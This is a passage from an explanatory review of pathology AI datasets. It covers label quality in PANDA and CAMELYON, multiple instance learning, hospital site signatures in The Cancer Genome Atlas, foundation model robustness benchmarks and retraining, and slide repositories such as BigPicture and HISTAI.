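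| Radboud and Karolinska, 545 biopsies | Panels of three and four specialists | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States, 741 biopsies | Panel of six specialists | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Karolinska University Hospital, 330 biopsies | Egevad alone | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

The last two columns describe one representative algorithm. On the US slides, it misclassified about 63 of 254 benign biopsies as cancer. The organisers attribute this mainly to differences between the training and test data, and to decision thresholds that the teams had set using only European slides. They suggest recalibrating an algorithm on local samples before using it in a new laboratory.

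Twenty US pathologists also graded 237 of the American biopsies. Overall, they agreed with the specialists almost as closely as the algorithms did (0.820 compared with 0.828). The pathologists missed more cancers, 7.3% on average compared with the algorithms' 1.9%, but raised far fewer false alarms. The representative pathologist correctly identified 95.0% of the benign biopsies, and the representative algorithm 75.0%. The algorithms would therefore be better suited to catching cancers that pathologists miss than to replacing pathologists.

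The US result is the stronger evidence that the algorithms work elsewhere. The other outside set came from a different laboratory and scanner, but Egevad graded both it and Karolinska's training slides, so an algorithm that had learned Egevad's grading habits would score higher on it.

Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, suggest that patient overlap between the training and test sets may have inflated the competition's scores. This is unlikely for the results in the table, because the organisers kept all of a patient's biopsies in the same set. But anyone who now splits the public images at random risks putting one patient's biopsies in both sets. The public images average five biopsies per patient, and according to the design document, the files carry no patient-specific information.

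### CAMELYON: a second stain for doubtful cases

The question in CAMELYON, whether breast cancer has spread to a lymph node, is easier to settle. Breast cancer that spreads usually reaches the sentinel lymph node first, so surgeons remove this node and pathologists search it for cancer cells. A deposit larger than 2 mm is a macro-metastasis, and one between 0.2 and 2 mm is a micro-metastasis. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, and may be a single cell on a slide several centimetres long.

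*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes slides supplied by five Dutch centres, including Utrecht. The first labels came from pathology reports written between 2006 and 2016, but people then checked every slide. For the 399 slides in the first release, CAMELYON16, a technician and a doctoral student outlined the cancer, and one of two breast pathologists reviewed their work. For the 1,000 slides in the second release, CAMELYON17, a general pathologist checked the labels.

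If the checkers were unsure about an H&E slide, they looked at the next section from the same block, stained for cytokeratin. Breast cancer cells contain this protein and the immune cells that fill a lymph node don't, so even a small cluster of cancer cells stands out. Dutch laboratories already have to use this stain when they find no cancer on the H&E slide. The checkers viewed the two scans side by side and transferred the answer to the H&E image, which is the one a model is given. The label therefore rests on evidence that isn't in that image, and some of the smallest deposits may be almost impossible to recognise from H&E alone.

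As another check, the competition's organisers re-examined slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the label, and corrected 3 of the 1,399. That is very few, but this method can't find mistakes that the algorithms also made.

A later team was less satisfied. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, had a pathologist recheck the whole collection and a senior colleague review the results. They corrected labels and outlines, added missing outlines, and removed 49 slides:

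- 26 showed the effects of earlier cancer treatment, such as scarring or dead tissue
- 12 were partly out of focus
- 7 had poor staining or were of poor quality in other ways
- 4 had suspicious areas that the reviewers couldn't classify

The new version, Camelyon+, labels eight CAMELYON16 slides as isolated tumour cells, although Litjens and colleagues had excluded such slides from that release. These may be borderline cases rather than mistakes, because a small difference in measurement can move a deposit across the 0.2 mm cutoff. Where the two versions disagree about whether a slide contains any cancer, the older label may be better if it came from the cytokeratin stain.

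The revision changed scores only slightly. On CAMELYON17, the best method's AUROC went from 0.950 to 0.959 with one set of image features and from 0.892 to 0.893 with another, though some methods changed rank. Removing the treated patients makes the comparison between methods cleaner but less realistic, because a hospital laboratory has to examine slides from those patients too. The quality of these labels matters beyond one competition, since 26 of the 73 studies covered by the systematic review *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes* used CAMELYON16.

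### Twelve cores and one diagnosis

A pathology report covers a whole specimen, while a slide shows one slice of it. Suppose a man has a biopsy with twelve cores, each on its own slide, and only core 7 contains cancer. The report's summary reads "prostate cancer, grade group 2". The accuracy of the slide labels depends on how a developer uses the report.

- If the developer gives the summary diagnosis to all twelve slides, eleven of the twelve labels are wrong. In a test set, a perfect model would seem to have missed eleven cancers out of twelve.
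- If the report lists each core and the slide numbers match, all twelve labels are right. Karolinska's data worked this way.
- If the report says that one core was positive but not which one, no single slide can have a reliable label. The developer can leave the patient out, or treat all twelve slides as one example with the label "cancer".

Even a label for the right core may not match the image. A laboratory often cuts a core at several depths, and the cancer may appear only in the deepest section. If the archive scanned the first section, the image of core 7 is labelled "cancer" but shows none. Lymph nodes raise the same problem because pathologists must examine at least three levels of a sentinel node, as Litjens and colleagues note.

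The chain of identifiers that Schüffler and colleagues describe at Sloan Kettering shows where such errors enter. A diagnosis stored under the case number applies to everything below it, which may be several parts, many blocks and dozens of slides. To label a slide correctly, someone has to match the diagnosis to the right block and section, and many old reports don't contain enough detail for that.

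The pathologist also knew more than any one slide shows. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) notes that pathologists normally look at all of a patient's biopsies before making a diagnosis. A doubtful area in core 3 may look more like cancer once the pathologist has found cancer in core 7.

Chest X-ray labels have a similar weakness, because software extracted them from reports that left out some findings. But an X-ray report normally describes the images in the file, while a pathology report may describe tissue that nobody scanned.

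### Learning from slide-level labels

Researchers adapted a method called multiple instance learning to train on slide-level labels without outlining any tumours. It treats the slide as a bag and its patches as the items inside. At least one patch must contain cancer if the bag is labelled "cancer", and none does if it is labelled "no cancer".

In the simplest version, training repeats four steps:

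1. The network gives every patch a score between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like cancer.
2. The highest score becomes the score for the slide: with patch scores p₁ to pₙ, the slide's score is max(p₁, …, pₙ).
3. The software compares this score with the slide's label.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the top patch's score if the slide has cancer, and to lower it if not.

At first, the highest-scoring patch on a cancer slide is little more than a guess. The network learns much from the slides without cancer, because any high score on them must be a false alarm. As it learns to score normal tissue low, the patches that still score highly on the cancer slides are increasingly the ones with cancer.

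Campanella and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can be trained on a hospital's everyday slides without anyone outlining the tumours. Their study, from Sloan Kettering, covered prostate biopsies, skin cancers and lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence with clinical-grade performance*, put the dataset at 44,732 slides from about 15,000 cases. That is more than 30 times the size of CAMELYON. The AUROC for telling cancer from non-cancer was 0.986, according to *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*.

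The latter paper also describes two limits. Sloan Kettering's laboratory system stored diagnoses in fixed fields, so software could retrieve many of the labels, but most laboratories write free-text reports that someone must interpret. The model also had to choose only between cancer and no cancer, which is much less than a pathologist reports.

Multiple instance learning also can't correct a wrong slide label. If all twelve slides in the example are labelled "cancer", the network learns to raise its score for the most suspicious patch of normal tissue on each of the eleven without cancer. Putting the twelve slides in one bag avoids this, but the network then has to search many more patches for each label. The highest-scoring patch need not show disease, and on a slide with Karolinska's pen marks it could be the patch with the ink.

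Newer versions weight and combine all the patches instead of relying on one. Most of the leading PANDA teams used a related approach, in which a network takes a sample of patches and predicts the grade for the whole biopsy. Many methods now start from a pathology foundation model, a general image model trained on large numbers of slides, usually without labels. Ling and colleagues tested 12 ways of combining patches on Camelyon+, using features from several of these models.

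The methods are good at deciding whether a node contains cancer but bad at recognising isolated tumour cells. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, offers two explanations. Only 54 of the 1,350 slides belong to this category, compared with 871 without cancer. The categories also differ in the size of the deposit, not in how the cells look, and the basic rule that one positive patch makes a slide positive contains no information about size. More slides would help with the shortage but would not supply the missing information about size.

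Detailed labels therefore remain valuable, but they are slow to produce. For PANDA-PLUS, a team at Brigham Young University spent about three years marking the glands on 546 PANDA slides. Students marked the glands, and a pathologist with more than 30 years' experience verified their work. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine of these slides to test whether foundation models recognise the slide instead of the disease.

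### Checking an old label

As long as the paraffin block survives, a laboratory can check a doubtful label by using a different stain, as was done for CAMELYON, or by sequencing the tumour's DNA. Radiologists can only reread an old CT scan or compare it with what doctors found later.

Later findings can still provide a strong label. Grand Challenge's *Data Splits* describes the hidden test set of PANORAMA, a competition to detect pancreatic cancer on CT. Surgery or a biopsy confirmed every positive case, and a patient counts as negative only if no such cancer appeared within 36 months of the scan. Labelling this way takes years and excludes patients without adequate follow-up. It also depends on pathology, so any error in reading the tissue carries over into the radiology label.

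A small biopsy may have no tissue left to recut after the original diagnosis and molecular tests, and even when tissue remains, the lesion may be gone. At 4 micrometres per section, a cluster of cells 0.2 mm across spans about 50 sections, and a single cell only three or four. A technician must also shave an old block's surface flat before cutting a usable section, which wastes some of the tissue nearest the original slide. A new section that shows cancer therefore supports an old label of cancer, but one without cancer doesn't disprove it, because the original slide may have contained the last of the tumour.

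In PANDA, antibody stains helped determine whether some of the test biopsies contained cancer, but no stain or DNA test shows whether a gland is pattern 3 or pattern 4. Pathologists set that boundary by convention, so a panel's consensus is the best available label for the grade. Whether the grade predicts what happens to the patient is a separate question that follow-up could test, but Bulten and colleagues did not compare the algorithms' grades with patients' outcomes.

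## The Cancer Genome Atlas and after: models that recognise the hospital

A model trained on PANDA can improve its score slightly by recognising which of two centres a biopsy came from. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection used in much of pathology AI, has slides from about 140 sources whose patients differ in cancer type, stage, ancestry and survival.

### A genetics project that became a training set

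The US government started the Atlas in 2006 to catalogue the genetic changes in common cancers. This took more tumours than any one hospital could supply, so hospitals and commercial tissue banks in several countries sent samples for sequencing. Pathologists used slides to check what each sample contained, because normal cells dilute a tumour's DNA. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule that at least 80% of a sample's cell nuclei had to belong to the tumour. The rule probably excluded many cancers that grow as scattered cells among normal tissue.

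AI developers took up the slides because they came with labels. Laboratories had already sequenced the tumours, and the Atlas often records how long the patient survived. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, count more than 20,000 slide images from 24 types of tumour. They list studies that used these images to predict mutations, gene activity and survival from an H&E slide. In several of those studies, the models were tested only on Atlas slides. Developers also train foundation models on the Atlas. Ebbert and Della Corte report that one of these, Phikon, was trained on 40 million patches from Atlas slides.

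Every sample's code in The Cancer Genome Atlas includes two characters for its source and cancer type. Code 02, for example, means a glioblastoma (a brain tumour) from MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas. Dehkharghanian and colleagues used these codes to trace 8,579 slides to 141 sources. Of these, 24 supplied 74% of the slides, and about 57 supplied only one type of cancer. A model that recognises one of those 57 sources can predict the cancer type without using any features of the tumour.

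### Identifying the source from the tissue

Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the source of a slide, separately for each of six cancers. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide, and the networks received only that area, so they could not use pen marks as clues. The AUROC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer.

Differences between the patients might have explained this, so the researchers trained another network on clinical facts alone, such as age, ancestry and stage. Its average AUROC was only 0.623. Clinical records leave out much that is visible in tissue, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the signal comes from how each source prepared its slides.

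The usual remedies are stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a reference, and colour augmentation, which varies the colours at random during training so that the model learns to ignore them. Howard and colleagues tried several versions of both, including conversion to greyscale. Greyscale made the source hardest to identify, but the average AUROC for identifying it stayed above 0.850 in every cancer with every form of normalisation.

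Much of the difference that remained between sources after normalisation was in texture, meaning how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Texture differed more than average colour did. Developers can't simply remove it as they might a colour cast, because texture also distinguishes one tumour from another.

A network can pick up these features without being trained to do so. Dehkharghanian and colleagues fed features from DenseNet, a network trained on everyday photographs, into a small classifier, which identified the correct source for 70% of slides from the 24 largest contributors. With features from KimiaNet, which has the same design but was trained to classify cancer types on the Atlas, accuracy was 86%.

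KimiaNet's advantage persisted within single cancer types, averaging 14 percentage points, so it did not arise just because knowing the cancer narrows down the source. The researchers conclude that KimiaNet learned to recognise sources because this helped it classify cancers. That is plausible, but some of the gain may arise because any network trained on tissue might describe tissue in more detail than one trained on photographs.

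### One model, two scores

Whether a site signature inflates a test score depends on how the researchers divide the slides into training and test sets. Suppose four hospitals contribute 100 patients each. A certain mutation is present in 80 tumours each at hospitals A and B, but in only 20 each at C and D. Suppose also that a model can recognise the hospital but has learned nothing about the mutation.

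If the researchers divide the patients at random, all four hospitals appear in the training set. The model learns to predict "mutation" for patients from hospitals A and B and "no mutation" for patients from C and D. It is right for 80% of the test patients, and its AUROC is 0.80.

If researchers train the model on slides from hospitals A and C and test it on slides from B and D, its answers depend on which training hospital the test slides resemble.

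| B's slides look like those from | D's slides look like those from | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 80% | 0.80 |
| A | A | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | C | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | A | 20% | 0.20 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average AUROC is 0.50, the same as random guessing. A second model that detects the mutation from the cells, and is right for 70% of patients at any hospital, scores 70% either way. The random split therefore ranks the useless model above this one.

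However, putting hospitals A and B in separate training and test sets may not expose the shortcut if both buy their stain from the same supplier (see the first row of the table).

Howard and colleagues made this comparison for 58 features of patients and tumours. They used threefold cross-validation, which divides the data into three parts, or folds, and uses each to test a model trained on the other two. Keeping each source within one fold lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict when sources were mixed across folds, 51 had a lower AUROC when each source was kept within one fold, and 20 could no longer be predicted.

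| Feature and cancer | AUROC, sources mixed | AUROC, sources apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colon and rectum | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK fusion (a gene rearrangement), lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years, squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colon and rectum | 0.788 | 0.712 |

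The networks could still recognise most features that pathologists can see in the cells. For instance, they could tell the two main types of breast cancer apart and predict whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors. They could also still predict many mutations that markedly affect the tissue, including BRAF mutations in bowel cancer.

Some of the losses may be due to chance, because several of the mutations are rare. The drop of 0.069 also has two causes that this test can't separate. The network can no longer use its shortcut, and the slides are in an unfamiliar style, which makes them harder to classify even for a model that doesn't rely on the shortcut. In either case, the lower score is the better guide for a hospital thinking of buying the software.

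The University of Chicago was the only source of breast cancer slides where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with sources mixed were more likely than models trained with sources kept apart to wrongly assign African ancestry to tissue from the university's European-ancestry patients. Only three of the 20 patients in this check had European ancestry, so the result illustrates the problem but can't reliably show its size. The risk is still serious. If patients at one hospital die sooner because their treatment starts late, a survival model could learn to give a poor prognosis to anyone whose slide has that hospital's colours.

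### Balancing the folds

Keeping each hospital's patients in a single fold can leave the folds unbalanced. If A and B in the example go in one fold and C and D in the other, the first fold has 160 patients with the mutation and the second has 40. A model trained on one fold would be tested on a very different mix of patients in the other, which distorts the score.

Howard and colleagues let an optimisation program choose the folds. For each source s and fold c, the program sets m(s,c) to 1 if the source goes into that fold and to 0 if not, and each source must go into exactly one fold. If n(s,f) is the number of patients from source s in class f, and k is the number of folds, the program minimises

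Σ over f and c of [ Σₛ m(s,c) · n(s,f) − Σₛ n(s,f) / k ]²

The first term in the brackets is the number of patients of a class that a fold receives, and the second is its fair share. In the example, each of the two folds should have 100 patients with the mutation and 100 without. Putting A with B misses all four targets by 60, so the error is 4 × 60² = 14,400. Putting A with C meets every target, so the error is zero and the program would choose either that split or the equivalent one, A with D.

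On the Atlas, the program matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation exactly for 32 of the 58 features. For seven, it left a fold more than ten patients off target, and all seven were in bowel cancer, where fewer sources had contributed. The method also works poorly when most of the labelled cases come from one source. One organisation supplied most of the bowel cancers with a known result for microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, so one fold contained more than three-quarters of the patients.

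Separating folds by hospital can also hide a true finding. If a link between tissue and mutation exists at only one hospital, perhaps because only that hospital treats a particular group of patients, a model trained on the others can't learn it. And no way of dividing the Atlas can test for a signature that all its slides share. Howard and colleagues still regard external validation as the gold standard, and recommend separated folds as an easy way to find out early which results are likely to fail it.

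### What a foundation model places close together

The networks discussed so far were each trained for one task. A foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and similar patches should get similar lists. Developers then train small classifiers on these features for many tasks, so a flaw in the features can affect all of them. Training rewards the foundation model for capturing recurring patterns, such as a laboratory's stain, which appears on every slide the laboratory makes.

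*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) proposed a robustness index to measure the problem. The study took 2,000 patches from the Atlas, covering five cancers and five sources, and found the 50 patches with the most similar features to each one. The index is the number of these matches with the same cancer divided by the number from the same source. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest score the paper highlights is 0.74, for Phikon-v2.

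When a simple classifier confused breast and colon cancer, they also checked which neighbours had caused the error. If the source made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same source as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

The newer benchmark PathoROB uses the same name for a different formula. Suppose a patch shows cancer and comes from hospital A, and these are its ten nearest neighbours:

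| Neighbours | Number | Role in the 2025 index | Role in PathoROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 4 | Added to both counts | Ignored |
| Cancer, hospital B | 3 | Same cancer | Counts for the model |
| Normal, hospital A | 2 | Same source | Counts against the model |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 | Ignored | Ignored |

The 2025 index for this neighbourhood is (4 + 3) / (4 + 2), or 1.17, and PathoROB's is 3 / (3 + 2), or 0.60. For a whole dataset, both formulas add up the counts for every patch before dividing. PathoROB's index ranges from 0 to 1, while the older one has no upper limit. When disease matches and hospital matches are equally common, PathoROB's index is 0.5 and the older one is 1. PathoROB leaves out neighbours that match in both respects because nobody can tell whether the disease or the hospital brought them close.

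### PathoROB, and a test within one hospital

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) report on the PathoROB benchmark in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes the benchmark as about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. The team tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. The team could identify a patch's hospital from the models' features alone with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger models trained on more varied slides did best, as did models trained on images and text together.

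In one of the team's examples, a classifier labelled an obviously malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. The team included staff of Aignostics, a company that sells pathology AI and uses PathoROB to promote its model, Atlas 2. That is a reason for other groups to check the results, and some have.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, also tested 20 models and found that the index leaves out most patches. On patches from CAMELYON, PathoROB's rule uses only 11 neighbours for each patch. For many patches, all 11 match in both cancer and hospital, so the patch adds nothing to either count. Between 10% and 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, which means the index compared models on different patches.

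The researchers' alternative works for every patch. It compares the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, d₁, with the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, d₂. The margin is (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁), which is positive if the diagnosis matters more than the hospital. The ranking of the models barely changed, which supports PathoROB's main results. But even for Virchow2, one of the two models with the highest typical margin, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

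Grisi and colleagues included a model trained on ordinary photographs for comparison. Its robustness index on CAMELYON was 0.561, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue. A high index therefore doesn't make a model useful, since the index measures only how strongly the model's representation of a slide reflects disease relative to the hospital the slide came from.

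Ebbert and Della Corte's nine-slide benchmark, PANDA-PLUS-Bench, tests for signatures of individual slides. The slides come from nine patients, all at Radboud, so differences between hospitals don't affect the results. Using the features of seven foundation models, a classifier identified the right slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% for guessing. Turning the images grey made little difference. Between 72% and 80% of the predicted Gleason patterns were correct when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% were correct on a slide that the classifier had not trained on.

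Ebbert and Della Corte attribute this gap to slide signatures, but the mixture of patterns on each slide must explain part of it. On one slide, 280 of the 377 patches are pattern 4. Based on their patch counts, guessing each slide's most common pattern without looking at the tissue would be right about 55% of the time on average. Always answering "pattern 4" would score about 46% on a new slide, and the weakest models hardly beat that. With nine slides, the benchmark gives good evidence that features identify the slide but only a rough idea of how much this harms grading.

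### When the link between hospital and diagnosis tightens

As with X-rays, recognising the hospital does harm when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital. They trained classifiers on features from six foundation models, using skin, breast and lung slides from four datasets with two centres each.

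They measured the link between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. With 100 slides from each centre, V is 0 if 50 slides at each show cancer, 0.5 if 75 do at one and 25 at the other, and 1 if all 100 do at one and none at the other. They kept the number of training slides constant and always tested on slides with no such link, so a classifier that relied on recognising the hospital would lose accuracy.

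Accuracy fell as V rose in most combinations of model and dataset. The best model, CONCH, averaged about 85% over the whole range with one type of classifier, and the worst, Kaiko, about 67%. CONCH and KEEP, which were both trained on text as well as images, stayed accurate on the Atlas's breast slides even when the link was strong. Perfect links occur in real data, including some COVID-19 X-ray datasets and any comparison between two Atlas sources that each supplied a single cancer.

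Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, a standard correction from genetics that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the features and reverses the effect. The score, which averages accuracy over all values of V, fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14, with an average loss of 0.63 percentage points. ComBat raised the score in 9 of 12 configurations on CAMELYON16 but lowered it in 11 of 12 on the Atlas's breast slides, in one case by 8.5 points.

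The experiment covers only two centres at a time and questions with two possible answers. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 models and also found that models with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy when the training data contained a shortcut (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.92). This is good evidence that the index measures something that matters in practice.

Other results are more reassuring. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) reports that ten models still did well at deciding whether a slide contained a tumour when the slides came from new centres and scanners. Their accuracy clearly dropped when they had to sort patches into several kinds of tissue. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, tested seven models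 on soft tissue tumours. Some performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, especially if the training set included a few slides with varied stains. As in Howard and colleagues' study, models seem to lose less accuracy on obvious visual differences than on subtle ones when the laboratory changes.

### Training the signature out

ComBat corrects features after the model has produced them. Two teams in 2026 retrained the models instead, and their robustness scores rose sharply.

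SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), uses a public dataset called PLISM. The dataset contains thin slices of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 versions of the H&E stain and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 images of nearly the same tissue. Software has aligned the images at 16,278 locations.

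Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations.
2. The model turns all 1,800 patches into features.
3. For each patch, training pulls its features towards those of the same location in the other combination, and pushes them away from the other 899 locations there.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can use only the tissue to find the match. The number of weights trained is less than 5% of the number in the original model, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps.

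Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues had earlier retrained ten models, raising their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87 (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). They work for the company Waiv and have released two of the ten models but not the method. The two teams' results are very close for the five models that both retrained.

| Model | PathoROB index before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
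|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

This agreement matters because outsiders can't inspect Filiot and colleagues' procedure. They also tested it on CAMELYON, where Phikon-v2's features initially grouped patches by hospital, regardless of whether they contained cancer. After retraining, the features grouped patches by whether they contained cancer instead, although none of the five hospitals had supplied slides for the retraining.

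Performance on other tasks improved only modestly. The 43% gain that Filiot and colleagues advertise is in a score built from rankings. The average result on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and agreement on PANDA grades did not change. SPECTRA's gains on 38 slide-level tasks were similar in size, at 0.009 to 0.038 AUROC.

Neither study shows that a retrained model makes better diagnoses at a hospital that was not in its training data. SPECTRA's developers say they measured the consistency of features and the performance of simple classifiers, not diagnostic accuracy. They also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so SPECTRA's scores on it are optimistic. The predicted probabilities became less reliable in four of the seven models, which matters if a laboratory acts only on predictions above a certain probability. Filiot and colleagues likewise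 acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure robustness on tasks such as predicting survival.

A more informative test would repeat Carretero and colleagues' experiment on the retrained models. The index predicted resistance to shortcuts among models that nobody had tuned for a high score, and it may predict less well once developers start doing so.

SPECTRA also consistently lowered scores on one test, in which models classify patches from the Atlas. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Many Atlas sources supplied only one type of cancer, so the models may have lost the shortcut of identifying the cancer from the source. They may equally have lost real information about the tumours, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

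### Signatures that belong to the patients

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their staining. Of the Atlas's larger sources of breast cancer slides, Howard and colleagues found only two where most patients' disease had progressed within three years. Ancestry, hormone receptors and tumour subtype also varied between sources. A model that recognises one of those two hospitals may partly be recognising aggressive cancer, which a pathologist would want it to detect.

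To compare biological and technical differences, Howard and colleagues ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from a single hospital in Pittsburgh. They labelled 23 slides as coming from another site, then varied how many showed tumours without oestrogen receptors and how many had slightly altered colours. The colour changes made the slides far easier to identify than the receptor differences did. With all 23 slides altered, the network identified them perfectly, and converting the images to grey lowered the AUROC only to 0.934. The researchers conclude that networks can identify a slide's source mainly because of technical differences. This fits their result with the clinical records, but they tested only one biological difference against one artificial colour change, and a difference in grade or tumour type might be easier to detect.

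Any correction is difficult because differences caused by cancer and differences caused by staining occur together. Suppose that cancer adds 10 to one of a model's features and hospital A's stain adds 4. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average for that feature.

| Share of patches with cancer, A and B | Hospital average, A and B | Cancer patch after correction, A and B | Normal patch after correction, A and B |
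|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 9 and 5 | 5 and 5 | −5 and −5 |
| 75% and 25% | 11.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 7.5 | −7.5 and −2.5 |
| 100% and 0% | 14 and 0 | 0 and none | none and 0 |

When both hospitals have equal shares of cancer, the correction works perfectly. In the second row, it removes part of the difference due to cancer along with the difference due to stain. Identical tissue scored 4 points higher at A before the correction and scores 5 points higher at B after it. In the last row, the correction removes the difference due to cancer altogether. ComBat is more refined and can allow for known diagnoses, but a new patient's diagnosis isn't known yet. No formula can separate the effects of stain and cancer in the last row, because the data contain no healthy patient from A and no cancer patient from B.

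Matched images avoid much of this problem, because a model can learn to ignore differences between scans of the same section without losing biological information. PLISM's different stains are slightly riskier, because each is on a neighbouring slice. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead made strong artificial changes to the images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) simulates stains that match measured values, so a laboratory can see how a particular staining change affects a model.

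These methods deal with differences in stains and scanners but not in the steps before them. PLISM's stains and scans all use the same prepared tissue, so a model can't learn from them to ignore differences in surgery or time in formalin. Grisi and colleagues point out that a hospital label doesn't separate these causes either, because it covers all of them.

The paraffin blocks could help separate the effects of biology from those of staining. Howard and colleagues recommend studying collections that a single centre has stained and scanned. Where the Atlas's contributors still have their blocks, one laboratory could cut new sections, stain them together and scan them on one machine. The remaining differences between hospitals would come mainly from the patients and how each hospital fixed the tissue. Testing SPECTRA and the original models on those slides would help explain the 5 points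 SPECTRA lost. If the original models still did better, retraining had probably removed some biology, but if their advantage disappeared, they had probably been relying on the stain.

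## BigPicture, HISTAI and Graz: documenting slides for training

Researchers could show that models recognise which hospital a slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas came from because every sample's code identifies its source. Many slide collections don't even record the source. Three recent projects try to make slides easier to find, share and check. BigPicture is a European repository that pools slides from hospitals and drug companies, and HISTAI is an open dataset of more than 60,000 slides. The Medical University of Graz, in Austria, has a huge archive and is developing a way to catalogue what each slide shows.

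### Where the slides come from, and who may use them

In 2018 Pierre Moulin, then a pathology project leader at the drug company Novartis, saw that AI developers could train only on the slides their own institution had. Bristow (2026), in *AI Training*, interviewed Katrien Grünberg, one of the leaders of BigPicture, the project that followed. BigPicture started with 45 partners, including ten drug companies, and funding from the European Union. It aims to collect 3 million slides. Drug companies are to supply 2 million of these from non-clinical work, such as toxicity studies, so only a third would come from patient care.

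Some of the patients' slides come from collections that individual pathologists built up, which contain many rare and instructive cases. Others come from routine work and include many normal lymph nodes and common conditions. Specialist groups for liver, skin, lung and other fields recruit contributors and try to keep any one disease from dominating.

BigPicture's partners had submitted 65,407 slides by July 2025, about 2% of the target, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a progress report on the EU's research website. The count had reached 115,000 by the time two project members spoke to Zuraw in *How is the BigPicture Project using Foundation Models and AI*. Data protection law and negotiations over sharing agreements had delayed the project by 18 months. The partners signed the main agreement in July 2024, and contributors couldn't start uploading until the paperwork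 was finished.

Academic researchers and companies can apply to use the slides by describing their project. Either BigPicture's committee or the hospital that contributed the slides decides whether to grant a licence. Access is free for now, but Grünberg told Bristow that users might have to pay once the funding runs out.

Using HISTAI requires no such application. Its slides are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Nechaev, Pchelnikov and Ivanova (2025), in *HISTAI*, count 60,110 slides from 26,142 cases. Of these slides, 51,467 (86%) are of skin, so the dataset is much less varied than its eight subsets suggest. The researchers, who work for the company HistAI, describe the dataset as open-access, but they don't name the hospitals, give the years of collection, explain what the patients agreed to or set out the terms of reuse. A company that wanted to build a product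 on HISTAI would have to find out all of this separately.

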